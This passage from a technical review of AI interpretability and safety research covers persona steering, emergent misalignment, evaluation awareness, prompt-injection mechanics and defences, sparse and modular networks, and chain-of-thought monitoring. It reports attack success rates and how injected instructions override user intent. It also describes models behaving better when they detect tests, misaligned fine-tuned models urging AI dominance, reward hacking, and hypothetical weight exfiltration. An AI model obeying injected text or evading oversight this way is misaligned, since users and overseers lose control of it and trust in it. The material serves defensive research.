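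Chen and colleagues also tried adding the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning, which they call preventative steering. If the training data would push a model towards sycophancy, adding the sycophancy vector supplies that push, so training needs to change the weights less. The developers then remove the vector before using the model. This preserved general ability better than suppressing the trait after fine-tuning. However, *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) points out that the work recommending this method did not test refusals, even though a vector aimed at one behaviour can have its intended effect and still weaken safeguards.

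Persona vectors may also help explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour changes its behaviour much more widely. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave misaligned answers about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and some of those answers called for AI to dominate people.

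Later that year, two groups traced this to directions in activation space that different misaligned models share. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues used a direction from one misaligned model to suppress misalignment in others that had learned from different data. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to find a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that became more active in misaligned models. Steering with this feature could produce or reduce misalignment. The simplest reading is that the model already had a representation of a bad character and narrow training made that representation more active. Wang and colleagues also found that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour, which fits this reading.

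*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that persona vectors from early in pretraining could still steer the finished chat model, although in one model, Apertus-8B, early vectors for "evil" had almost no effect after chat training. Much of what alignment training selects or suppresses therefore seems to exist before that training begins.

### The direction that marks the assistant

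Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the character that chat models play by default. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with five prompts per role. They then averaged the activations for each role. These averages varied most along a direction running from fantastical roles to ones like evaluator and consultant, and the default assistant was close to the evaluator and consultant end.

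Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the assistant's average activation minus the average over all the roles. Moving activations away from the assistant made models more likely to claim human names and life histories, and doing so strongly made Llama and Gemma produce mystical prose. Applying the chat models' axis to base models shifted their text towards helpful human professions such as therapist. Post-training thus seems to build the assistant largely from characters the base model had already learned.

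Models also moved along the axis without any steering. In simulated conversations, coding and writing tasks kept them close to the assistant, while emotional conversations and discussions about the model's own nature moved them away. The latest user message predicted a model's position well, but not how far it had moved since its previous reply. The further a model was from the assistant on one turn, the more likely it was to answer a harmful question on the next, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance is still only a rough warning sign. The "angel" and "demon" personas are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon answered more harmful questions.

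To limit this drift, the team corrected only activations that fell below a threshold $\tau$. With $v$ scaled to length 1, the rule is

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0).$$

If the threshold is 5, an activation with a reading of 7 stays as it is, while one with a reading of 3 gets an extra $2v$. A constant push would change every activation, including those already normal.

The best settings applied this cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to prompts that assign the model a dangerous persona fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. This is among the better results for steering, but the team chose the settings by comparing many on these same tests, which tends to make the chosen ones look better than they are. Before the cap, the prompts drew harmful answers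 between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models, so after a 60% cut they would still do so more than a quarter of the time.

### Suppressing signs that a model knows it is being tested

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. If steering can weaken the model's internal representation of being tested, developers can check how much its good behaviour depends on recognising the test.

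Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that a scenario looked like a test, so before releasing it in 2025, Anthropic identified internal representations linked to this recognition and suppressed them during alignment evaluations. According to the model's system card, misaligned behaviour became more common in some of the tests, but it stayed somewhat less common than in Claude Sonnet 4, which rarely showed such awareness. Some of the newer model's apparent improvement therefore depended on recognising tests, but probably not all of it.

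The result is hard to interpret precisely. A steering vector could increase bad behaviour by damaging the model's judgement in general, or by making it less cautious about suspicious requests. Comparing it with random vectors of the same strength can help test the first explanation but not the second. A small effect does not prove that the model would behave well when unobserved, because the model may represent the test in another way that the vector doesn't capture.

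In 2025, Tim Hua and colleagues ran a cleaner test by training a model whose behaviour in deployment they knew. The model added type hints, a kind of annotation, to its code when it classified the prompt as an evaluation, and left them out otherwise. Steering made it act as if deployed even when the prompt contained a strong sign of a test, whereas telling it that it was deployed did not reliably work. They computed the steering vector from the model before this training, so the method did not require examples of the hidden behaviour. But type hints are harmless, and a model with an incentive to conceal something might be harder to steer.

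### How reliably steering controls behaviour

A steering vector's average effect can hide large differences between prompts. In 2024 Daniel Tan and colleagues found that the same vector often helped on some inputs and had the opposite effect on others, and that some vectors stopped working after reasonable changes to the prompt. *VSPO* (2026) describes steering as sensitive to how researchers build the vector and to the layer and strength they choose. It proposes using steering to vary a model's responses during reinforcement learning, so that the model learns the behaviour and no longer needs a vector.

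*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that steering adds little to some traits because they are already strong, and that the standard method can't extract a direction for others. A missing direction doesn't show that the model lacks the trait, because in some cases a vector from a related fine-tuned model still brought it out. Steerable traits can also interfere with each other when two are combined. The paper argues against treating traits as sliders that developers can adjust independently.

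Whether editing or training does more damage to a model's capabilities also depends on what researchers measure, so checking only one measure could mislead a developer. When Yang and colleagues edited Llama-3.1-8B's activations until its toxicity matched that of the DPO version, the edited model predicted text better than the DPO version did. But its continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped less with the real text, scoring 0.196 compared with 0.221 after DPO and 0.225 originally.

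The evidence therefore supports steering more strongly as a test of what a direction does than as a safeguard. A test can succeed if behaviour changes in a clear majority of cases and random vectors don't have the same effect. A safeguard also has to work on unusual prompts, including ones written to defeat it, without weakening refusals or other abilities that nobody thought to measure.

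## One stream of tokens for instructions and data: why prompt injection works

A chat model reads a system prompt from the developer, a message from the user and sometimes a web page or tool output fetched by an agent. Software joins these into one sequence of tokens, with marker tokens to show where each part begins and what role it has. The model looks up every token in the same embedding table and runs every position through the same blocks. As Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, the model therefore receives each token's identity and position, but not its source.

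Prompt injection exploits this gap. Developers of agents are most concerned about the form in which a model follows an instruction inside material it was only supposed to process, such as a web page. Other computer systems can reduce similar risks by marking regions of memory as non-executable, so that data stored there can't run as a program, but a standard transformer has no equivalent.

### Following one instruction through the network

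Suppose a user writes "Summarise this leaflet in English", and the leaflet happens to contain the sentence "Write in French".

The leaflet's "French" gets the same embedding it would have had in the user's message. In the first block, its keys and values are also the same, apart from positional information. For the model to record the source, some attention head has to attend from "French" to the marker that opened the document and add information about it to the residual stream. Attention heads can do this, but only if they learn to during training.

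The next blocks combine "Write", "in" and "French" into a representation of a request. At the last position before the reply, heads that attend to instructions compare their queries with the keys at both requests. If those keys don't reflect where each request came from, a head may score the two equally and split its attention evenly between them. The reply's first word could then be English or French, and if it is French, the rest will probably be French too.

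Real models spread this work over many heads, and well-trained ones usually ignore such a sentence.

### Teaching an order of priority

The most common defence leaves the architecture alone and trains the model to rank its sources. In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI called this ranking the instruction hierarchy. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, use the order system, developer, user, tool. The rule starts with the set $A$ of all possible responses and goes through the sources in that order. If $S$ is the set of responses that satisfy the next source's instructions, the rule narrows $A$ to the responses in both sets,

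$$A \leftarrow A \cap S \quad \text{unless } A \cap S = \emptyset.$$

When the two sets have no response in common, $A$ stays as it was and the model ignores that source's conflicting instructions.

A summary can't be entirely in both English and French, so the model should ignore the leaflet's instruction. But if the user had not named a language, a model that took this rule literally would use the one the leaflet specified. Requiring a model to follow a hierarchy when instructions conflict is therefore weaker than requiring it never to take instructions from data.

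Guo and colleagues train a model on tasks that each include a high-priority instruction and a short program that checks whether the response obeys it. A second model writes conflicting low-priority text and revises it against the current version of the model being trained. Reinforcement learning rewards responses that pass the check. Some tasks only look like conflicts, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.

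This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness on 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its robustness against human testers who adapted their attempts from 63.8% to 88.2%. Science and mathematics scores held steady, but the model's win rate in chat against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%, and its user preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

OpenAI has since trained its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that robustness to malicious instructions in third-party content rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra on OpenAI's own tests. Astra scored 99.99% on tests in which users try to override higher-priority instructions. Gray Swan, an outside testing company, used 1,810 selected attacks and estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against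 Sol.

Instructions that arrive through tools and documents remain harder to defend against. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that Sol's failure rate was already only about 0.05% on direct attacks, but higher on attacks through external content. Even low failure rates add up when attackers can try again. At 0.21% per attempt, and if attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts and an 88% chance in 1,000.

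### How models represent who is speaking

A model could pass these tests because it tracks where text came from, or because it has learned to recognise typical attacks. Only the first ability should carry over to attacks unlike those in training. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) used probes to look for that ability.

Ye and colleagues wrapped the same passages of web text in the markers for each of five roles: system, user, reasoning, reply and tool. They trained a linear probe to predict the role from the model's activations. Since only the markers differed between roles, the probe could learn only their effect. They then applied the probe to real conversations with four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters.

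Style mostly overrode the markers. When the researchers put users' messages inside tool markers, the probes still gave "user" a probability of 76–88% and "tool" no more than 20%. In a conversation about gardening, gpt-oss-20b's reasoning text scored 85% as reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with no markers and 85% inside user markers. Text also registered less as a system prompt the further it was from the start, and inserting more system markers didn't help.

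That last result fits an earlier paper, *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which found that fine-tuned models often identify roles by the type of task and by closeness to the beginning of the text. Changing the position numbers that a model receives for each role reduced its reliance on these shortcuts.

The probe's reading also predicted behaviour. In 1,000 trials with an agent, injected commands that the probe scored lowest as user text succeeded 2% of the time, and those it scored highest succeeded 70% of the time. Ye and colleagues conclude that current defences rely on memorised attack patterns, which is plausible for the models they probed. They did not test Astra, whose training might have changed how it represents roles.

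### Marking the source of every token

Wu and colleagues add the missing information at the input. Each token's starting vector becomes

$$x_j = e_{t_j} + p_{r_j},$$

where $e_{t_j}$ is the usual embedding and $p_{r_j}$ is one of four learned vectors, for system, user, data and the model's own output. Ignoring normalisation, this adds $x_i W_{QK}\, p_{r_j}^\top / \sqrt{d}$ to a first-block head's score for position $j$. The extra term is the same for every token from one source, so a head can learn to attend less to a whole document without first finding its marker. The signal also doesn't fade in a long document, because every token carries it.

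Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on ordinary instructions. The model resisted 50.6% of simple injections with markers alone and 66.4% with the added embedding. Adding the embedding barely changed a measure of ordinary response quality (72.7% to 72.1%). When the training data included injections, both versions resisted over 99% of similar ones. On unfamiliar variations, the version with the added embedding resisted 90.3%, compared with 82.9% for markers alone. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers limited protection against attackers who adapt to it.

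Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the embeddings of data tokens instead. They do this once, before the first block:

$$(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4, \dots) \mapsto (-x_2, x_1, -x_4, x_3, \dots)$$

The new vector has the same length as the original and is perpendicular to it, since $-x_1x_2 + x_2x_1 = 0$ for each pair. The rotation is fixed and adds no parameters. Zverev and colleagues then fine-tuned six pretrained models on about 52,000 ordinary instruction examples, none containing injections.

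The separation test places an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scores highly if it follows the instruction when it appears in the instruction part and ignores it when it appears in the data part. The quality columns show how often a judge preferred the model's responses to those of an older GPT-3.5 model.

| Model | Separation: markers only | Separation: added embedding | Separation: rotation | Quality: markers only | Quality: rotation |
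|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 68.5% | 81.0% | 80.3% | 78.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 62.2% | 80.9% | 81.3% | 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 41.9% | 64.1% | 85.3% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 34.7% | 71.4% | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Averaged over all six models, rotation cut the success rate of injections from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of documents and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. But it also made some models less likely to carry out instructions at all. On a test of this, Mistral 7B fell from 45.0% to 25.3%. Zverev and colleagues treat Mistral as the only model with a sizeable drop, but Llama 3.1 8B also fell, from 70.3% to 63.0%.

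The added embedding did much worse here than in the original study. It raised resistance only from 54.7% to 55.8% on the benchmark and base model that Wu and colleagues had used. The training data and settings differed, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but the original gain may not be robust.

Probes suggest that rotation worked better because the added embedding's effect fades in later layers. With either method, a probe could separate instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly at the input, but in later layers it did no better with the added embedding than with markers alone. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) therefore adds a source vector at every layer. To check that the model used the rotation, Zverev and colleagues removed it from the injected tokens, and the model followed the injected instructions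 almost twice as often.

Results from the same probes complicate Ye and colleagues' conclusion that role boundaries dissolve inside the model. Even with markers alone, a probe could reliably separate instructions from data after several layers. Standard models may therefore represent the source of the text in one direction, while the heads that follow instructions use a different direction that style can influence.

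### Limiting what each head reads

Rotation has fared badly in agents. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, tried several ways of adapting it to gpt-oss-20b, but the resulting models almost completely lost the ability to call tools. Their own method leaves the embeddings and all the original weights unchanged. It multiplies each head's attention by a learned gate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the reading position and the position it reads are trusted:

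$$\tilde{a}_{ij} = \frac{\gamma_{r_i r_j}\, e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} \gamma_{r_i r_k}\, e^{s_{ik}}}$$

In the leaflet example, a head that scored both requests equally gave each 50% of its attention. With a gate of 1 for the user's message and 0.1 for the leaflet, the split becomes 91% to 9%. Other heads can still attend to the leaflet normally, which the model needs in order to summarise it.

Shilov and colleagues trained 18,432 gate values for gpt-oss-20b and compared the result with SecAlign, which trains 38 million parameters on the same preference data. Attackers trained against these models with reinforcement learning succeeded up to 97% of the time against the original model, 85% against SecAlign and 10% against the gated model. A similar attacker reached 36% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. On a knowledge test with five worked examples in the prompt, the original model scored 68.3%,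 the gated model 67.2%, SecAlign 59.4% and the rotated model 52.1%.

Attacks still worked on gated models, but attackers with full access to the weights needed about three times as much computation to succeed half the time. Gating also reduced the share of tasks that Llama 3.3 70B completed on one of the agent benchmarks from 33.7% to 18.3%. It can also make a model worse at reporting an attack. The original gpt-oss-20b flagged 11% of injections in emails, but only 3% after gating. A minority of heads had learned to attend more to untrusted text, and with only their gates switched on, the model flagged 28%.

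When Shilov and colleagues repeated Ye and colleagues' role probes, the probes classified tool outputs as tool text much more accurately in the gated model and were less likely to classify injected commands as user text. The gating method does not apply directly to linear attention, which has no softmax weights to gate.

### Architecture or training?

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) presents a proof that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented in models with shared embeddings and no enforced separation between instructions and data. Developers also need to know how low the failure rate can go. A standard transformer can in principle track where each token came from. One attention head that always attended to the latest role marker could copy the role to every token after it, as long as the software stopped outsiders from inserting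 real markers. The architecture doesn't enforce this behavior, so the model has to learn it in training, and attackers look for inputs on which the learned behavior fails.

The comparison between gates and SecAlign is the best evidence that architecture matters, because both were trained on the same data with the same objective. But that data was narrow, and Shilov and colleagues expect more varied data to improve both methods. OpenAI's results show that much heavier training can make failure rates very low, at least on the attacks it tested.

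Even perfect knowledge of each token's source would not fully solve prompt injection. A user who asks an agent to install a program usually wants it to follow the instructions that come with the program. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that whether an instruction is legitimate depends on context, which an attacker can misrepresent. Rules strict enough to stop this will also block legitimate requests.

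A decisive experiment would train two large models on the same data, with the same adversarial training, but give only one of them a source signal, then let attackers adapt to each. If the gap in attack success rates closed as training increased, training could make up for the missing boundary. If the model without the signal levelled off at a higher rate, the architecture would be the cause. An easier test would be to run role probes on a heavily trained model such as Astra. If the probes still classified user-style text in a tool's output as user text, even though attacks failed, the model's robustness would probably come from recognising attacks, and new kinds of attack would be more likely to succeed.

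## Sparse and modular networks: does a different design make a model easier to interpret?

Most methods so far are attempts to recover the structure of a model that is already trained. Developers could instead constrain the network during training, either by limiting how many neurons and connections it uses at once or by controlling which parts learn what.

### Limiting how many neurons are active

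An early attempt changed only the nonlinear function in the feed-forward layers. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced it with

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \mathrm{softmax}(x),$$

where $x$ holds the inputs to all the neurons in a layer. Four neurons with inputs $(4, 0, 0, 0)$ give about $(3.8, 0, 0, 0)$, while inputs of $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ give only 0.25 each. The function favours activity in one neuron over the same activity spread across several, which discourages superposition.

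In blinded tests, more neurons seemed to match an understandable concept, with little or no loss in performance. But the function only shrinks weak activations, and the design adds a normalisation step that can scale them back up. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) point out in *Sparse Transformer* that the design can hide a neuron's extra meanings without eliminating them.

Korznikov and colleagues instead set a hard limit of eight active neurons per layer for each token. Their model has 8,192 neurons in each layer and sets all but the eight largest activations to zero. To test how interpretable a neuron was, they had a language model describe the passages that activated it most, then use the description to predict whether other passages would activate it. These predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and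 50% for guessing. The ordinary model needed only 1,024 neurons per layer, an eighth as many as the more interpretable model. Both models have five layers and were trained only on children's stories.

Researchers can also use a model with readable neurons to test the dictionary methods described earlier, because they know what the dictionary should contain. In one such test, a transcoder's output vectors matched the real neurons better than a sparse autoencoder's did, with average cosine similarities of 0.71 and 0.47.

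### Removing most of the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited the connections between neurons by keeping only the largest entries in each weight matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. The matrices started out dense and became sparser over the first half of training, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which makes it hard to spread one concept over many entries.

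The OpenAI team trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything outside the circuit was frozen at its average activation. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as the circuits found in dense models that predicted text equally well. Removing a circuit from the full model severely damaged the model's performance on that task.

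One circuit decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. Let $d_j$ be 1 if token $j$ opens a string with a double mark and 0 otherwise, and let $s_j$ be the same for a single mark. Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer compute, in effect,

$$k_j = d_j + s_j, \qquad v_j = d_j - s_j.$$

A later attention head uses the first as its key and the second as its value. Its query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening mark, whether single or double. Its output, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, which raises the logit of the matching closing mark. The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. By comparison, the 26 heads in GPT-2 small's name-tracking circuit contain about five million weights.

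Researchers used another circuit to predict a failure. The circuit detects nested lists using two attention heads. One averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens, and the other checks whether the average is high enough. Two open brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but among 40 tokens they average only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way.

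### Whether the small circuits are the real ones

For *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and a less consistent advantage on the third. But the search could also find circuits for things the model didn't do. A circuit that predicted "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one needed about 30 nodes to reach more than 95% accuracy. A sensible task, predicting "he" or "she", took about 10.

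In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The prompts used for the search always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The full model was right on 81% of prompts with two names of the same gender, so it can't have relied on that shortcut. Many of the circuits got nearly all of these prompts wrong.

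Normalisation contributed to the problem. Removing most of the network shrinks the residual stream, so the last normalisation step magnifies the circuit's output. Holding the divisor at its original value made the circuits much larger. Drori also set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, which may be more faithful. He blames the search method and doesn't reject sparse training.

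In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided the search by testing single weights. They deleted one nonzero weight at a time from the feed-forward layers, had a language model write a short rule for when the deletion mattered, and checked the rule on new text. They found reliable rules for 15% of the sampled weights in Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6% in Drori's sparse model, but only 1.5% in a dense model of the same design as Drori's. This is better evidence that sparse training itself helps, although most of the nonzero weights still have no short explanation.

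### The cost of sparse weights, and a bridge to dense models

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of equal ability. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights break up those blocks. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to become as capable as frontier models. Barez and colleagues report that it is still difficult to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while gpt-oss-120b has more than a thousand times as many.

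Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside an already trained dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before every attention and feed-forward layer. They penalised translation errors during training. They also ran hybrids, which use the earlier layers of one model and the later layers of the other, connected by a bridge, and trained them to bring their predictions closer to the dense model's.

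In one test, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. The dense model had only four layers. The tests show that a translated edit can control the dense model's answer, but they don't show that both models compute the answer in the same way.

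### Do mixture-of-experts models specialise?

Mixture-of-experts models already divide their feed-forward layers into parts, though developers adopted the design to save computation. A router scores the experts as $r(x) = x W_r$, and the layer adds up the outputs of the $K$ experts with the highest scores. If $T$ is that set and $E_i$ is expert $i$,

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_{i \in T} g_i\, E_i(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{r_i(x)}}{\sum_{k \in T} e^{r_k(x)}}.$$

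With $K = 2$ and scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the first two experts get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the model skips the others. Anyone running the model can record which experts it uses, but the record is useful only if the experts have recognisable roles.

The evidence on those roles is mixed. In 2024 Albert Jiang and colleagues at Mistral AI found no obvious link between topics and experts in Mixtral, although the router often sent the same kinds of token, such as indentation in code, to the same expert. Fuzhao Xue and colleagues found that routing in their OpenMoE models depended mostly on the token itself and little on its context. However, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found experts in OLMoE that handled much more text from certain sources, such as scientific papers, than chance would predict.

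Newer models also show some specialisation. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) identified the eight experts in each layer of three open models whose use rose most on biosecurity text. When they added copies of these experts, the copies made up only 3–6% of the experts but received 17–27% of the routing weight on such text before any training. Biosecurity text has a distinctive vocabulary, so this result doesn't show whether the experts respond to the topic or to particular tokens.

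Experts may also have less superposition than dense layers. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that, in experts, a probe reading a single neuron often detects a concept almost as well as one reading many, while single-neuron probes do worse in dense models. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found a similar advantage in toy models with artificial data. However, Korznikov and colleagues cite 2026 work in which the active parts of mixture-of-experts models still had several meanings each. These findings can both be true, because a good single-neuron probe shows that a concept has its own neuron, but that neuron may also respond to things the test left out.

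Some safety behaviour depends heavily on a small share of the experts. In 2025 Mohsen Fayyaz and colleagues made the answers of several open models safer or less safe by switching selected experts on or off. This concentration could make safety behaviour easier to monitor, but also easier for anyone with the weights to damage.

### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

Unlearning works better when researchers know which weights store a fact, as Boglioni and colleagues found for email addresses. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) choose those weights during training. Normally every training example can update every weight, but they multiply the gradients by a mask that depends on the example, so that chosen text changes only a chosen part of the network. Developers can delete that part afterwards.

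The obvious alternative is data filtering, which leaves the unwanted text out of training. Filtering fails when labels are incomplete, because the model learns from every passage that the filter misses. Gradient routing can still work, through what Cloud and colleagues call absorption:

1. Labelled text creates useful features in the removable part.
2. Those features also help to predict similar text that nobody labelled.
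3. The rest of the network then has less error to correct, so it learns less about the subject.

In one model, the researchers confined learning about the token "California" to one entry of the residual stream. That entry also came to represent "Oregon" and "Sacramento", which they had not selected.

In models trained on children's stories, gradient routing removed a topic better than filtering the training data whenever some labels were missing. With complete labels, the model trained on filtered data was the most resistant to relearning the topic. Routing also hurt performance on the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

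In *Beyond Data Filtering*, a paper from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reduced that damage by masking the updates to the weights themselves. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, reserving one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each block for biology. Articles labelled as biology updated only the reserved weights. For some of the other articles, the team set the reserved weights to zero so that the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole network normally.

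After deletion, the model predicted biology text worse than filtered models that were equally good on general topics. This held even against a filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The team then fine-tuned each model on biology until it matched an ordinary one:

| How the biology was removed | Fine-tuning steps to relearn it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (a method called RMU) | 50 |
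| Filtering out biology articles | 325 |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 |
| Masked training, then deletion | 350 |

The masked model's general performance matched what an ordinary model would reach with about 5% less computation. Shilov and colleagues expect that, as with filtering, a user could still supply the missing information in the prompt.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several removable modules and to models of up to 5 billion parameters. An 800-million-parameter model had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. With different modules switched off, it performed much like five separate models, each trained on a different filtered dataset. A developer could therefore give a vetted laboratory the virology module and withhold it from everyone else.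 Adding small trained adapters to a filtered model worked about as well as the modules in the main tests, but was less effective when half the data had no labels. Anthropic has not used the method in its production models.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

These methods require training from scratch. Jin and colleagues instead add removable experts to an already trained mixture-of-experts model. They copy the experts whose use increases most from general text to hazardous text, then let hazardous text update only the copies and general text update only the originals. After deleting the copies, they apply RMU to the remaining weights.

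On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B fell from 83.2% to 32.4%. Jin and colleagues report that deleting the experts lowered general knowledge by less than three points. Compared with the original model, however, the general-knowledge score fell by 5.2 points, from 82.4% to 77.2%. Deletion also produces only part of the drop in the hazardous-biology score. In another model, Intern-S2, it lowered that score from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the score reached 29.6% only after RMU, an unlearning method.

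Further training on ordinary instructions raised Qwen's hazardous score to 42.8%, compared with 78.3% for a model treated with RMU alone. However, the removable experts were still in place during this training and could absorb hazardous knowledge, and Jin and colleagues deleted them afterwards. The comparison therefore supports using the method when developers train their own model further before release. It doesn't show how well a public model would resist fine-tuning by someone who never had those experts.

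The same approach can confine behaviour as well as knowledge. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used removable neurons to reduce cheating on training tasks. They did this in models of up to 8 billion parameters with reinforcement learning and up to 32 billion with fine-tuning on examples.

### How the designs compare

| Design | What it constrains | What becomes readable | Largest scale | Cost |
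|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few active neurons | Neurons used per token | Most single neurons | Five layers, children's stories | Eight times as many neurons |
| Sparse weights | Connections between neurons | Small circuits and some single weights | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100–1,000 times the computation |
| Mixture of experts | Experts used per token | Which experts ran, and perhaps more single neurons | Over 100 billion parameters | None extra, since developers already use it for efficiency |
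| Masked training from scratch | Which weights a subject can update | Where that subject is mainly stored | 5 billion parameters | About 5% of computation in a 254-million-parameter model |
| Experts added to a finished model | Which experts a subject can update | Where part of that subject is stored | 35 billion parameters | 4–6 points of general knowledge when removing biosecurity |

Masked training and added experts scale better than sparse weights partly because they are meant to do less. They let researchers tell which weights store one chosen subject, but the computation inside those weights is as hard to interpret as before.

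To save compute in a similar way, Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model with bridges to a frontier model, but only on text that involves a single important behaviour, such as deception or refusal. The bridges would have to be much more reliable than in the first tests. Otherwise, a clear circuit in the sparse model could differ from what the frontier model does.

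## Why long reasoning has to be written down in a standard transformer

Most of the methods so far read or change a model's activations. Developers can also oversee a model more simply, by reading its chain of thought. This works only if the important reasoning appears there, and the transformer's design is one reason to expect that some of it must.

### The serial bottleneck

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases the argument on the fact that only sampled tokens can carry results from late blocks back to the first one. If gpt-oss-120b reaches an intermediate result in block 30, at most six more of its 36 blocks can build on it, however many other tokens the model writes. If the model writes the result down as a token, all 36 blocks can work on it in the next pass and produce another result to write down.

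In a 36-block transformer, a chain of dependent steps can run through at most 36 blocks without passing through a sampled token. If the model writes 1,000 tokens, the chain can run through up to 36,000 blocks. Reading earlier results from the KV cache doesn't raise the 36-block limit.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that on sufficiently hard tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can by default understand what it writes there. The first claim follows from the architecture, but the second depends on training, in which models learn from human writing and so tend to use words the way people do.

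Models also write out reasoning that they could have done silently. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training, and nobody knows how much of this reasoning they needed to write down and how much they wrote out of habit. Further training could remove only the habit, because the need comes from the architecture. Severe harms, such as a model secretly copying its own weights off a company's servers, probably take long planning, so the distinction matters most for them.

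### What complexity theory proves

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes the argument precise using Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path. Gates that don't depend on one another can work at the same time, so depth counts the steps that must happen in sequence.

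Their theorems concern transformers with a fixed number of layers and inputs of growing length $n$:

- If the transformer answers immediately and stores each number with a fixed number of bits, it can compute only functions in a class called AC⁰. Circuits for these functions have a fixed depth, a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of $n$, and only AND, OR and NOT gates. Such circuits can't tell whether a long string of bits contains an even number of 1s.
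- If the number of bits may grow with $\log n$, and the numbers are in fixed-point format, the limit rises to TC⁰, whose circuits can also take majority votes.
- If the transformer may write $T$ tokens first, it can compute anything that a circuit of $T$ gates can, even with a fixed number of bits and a width that grows only with $\log n$.

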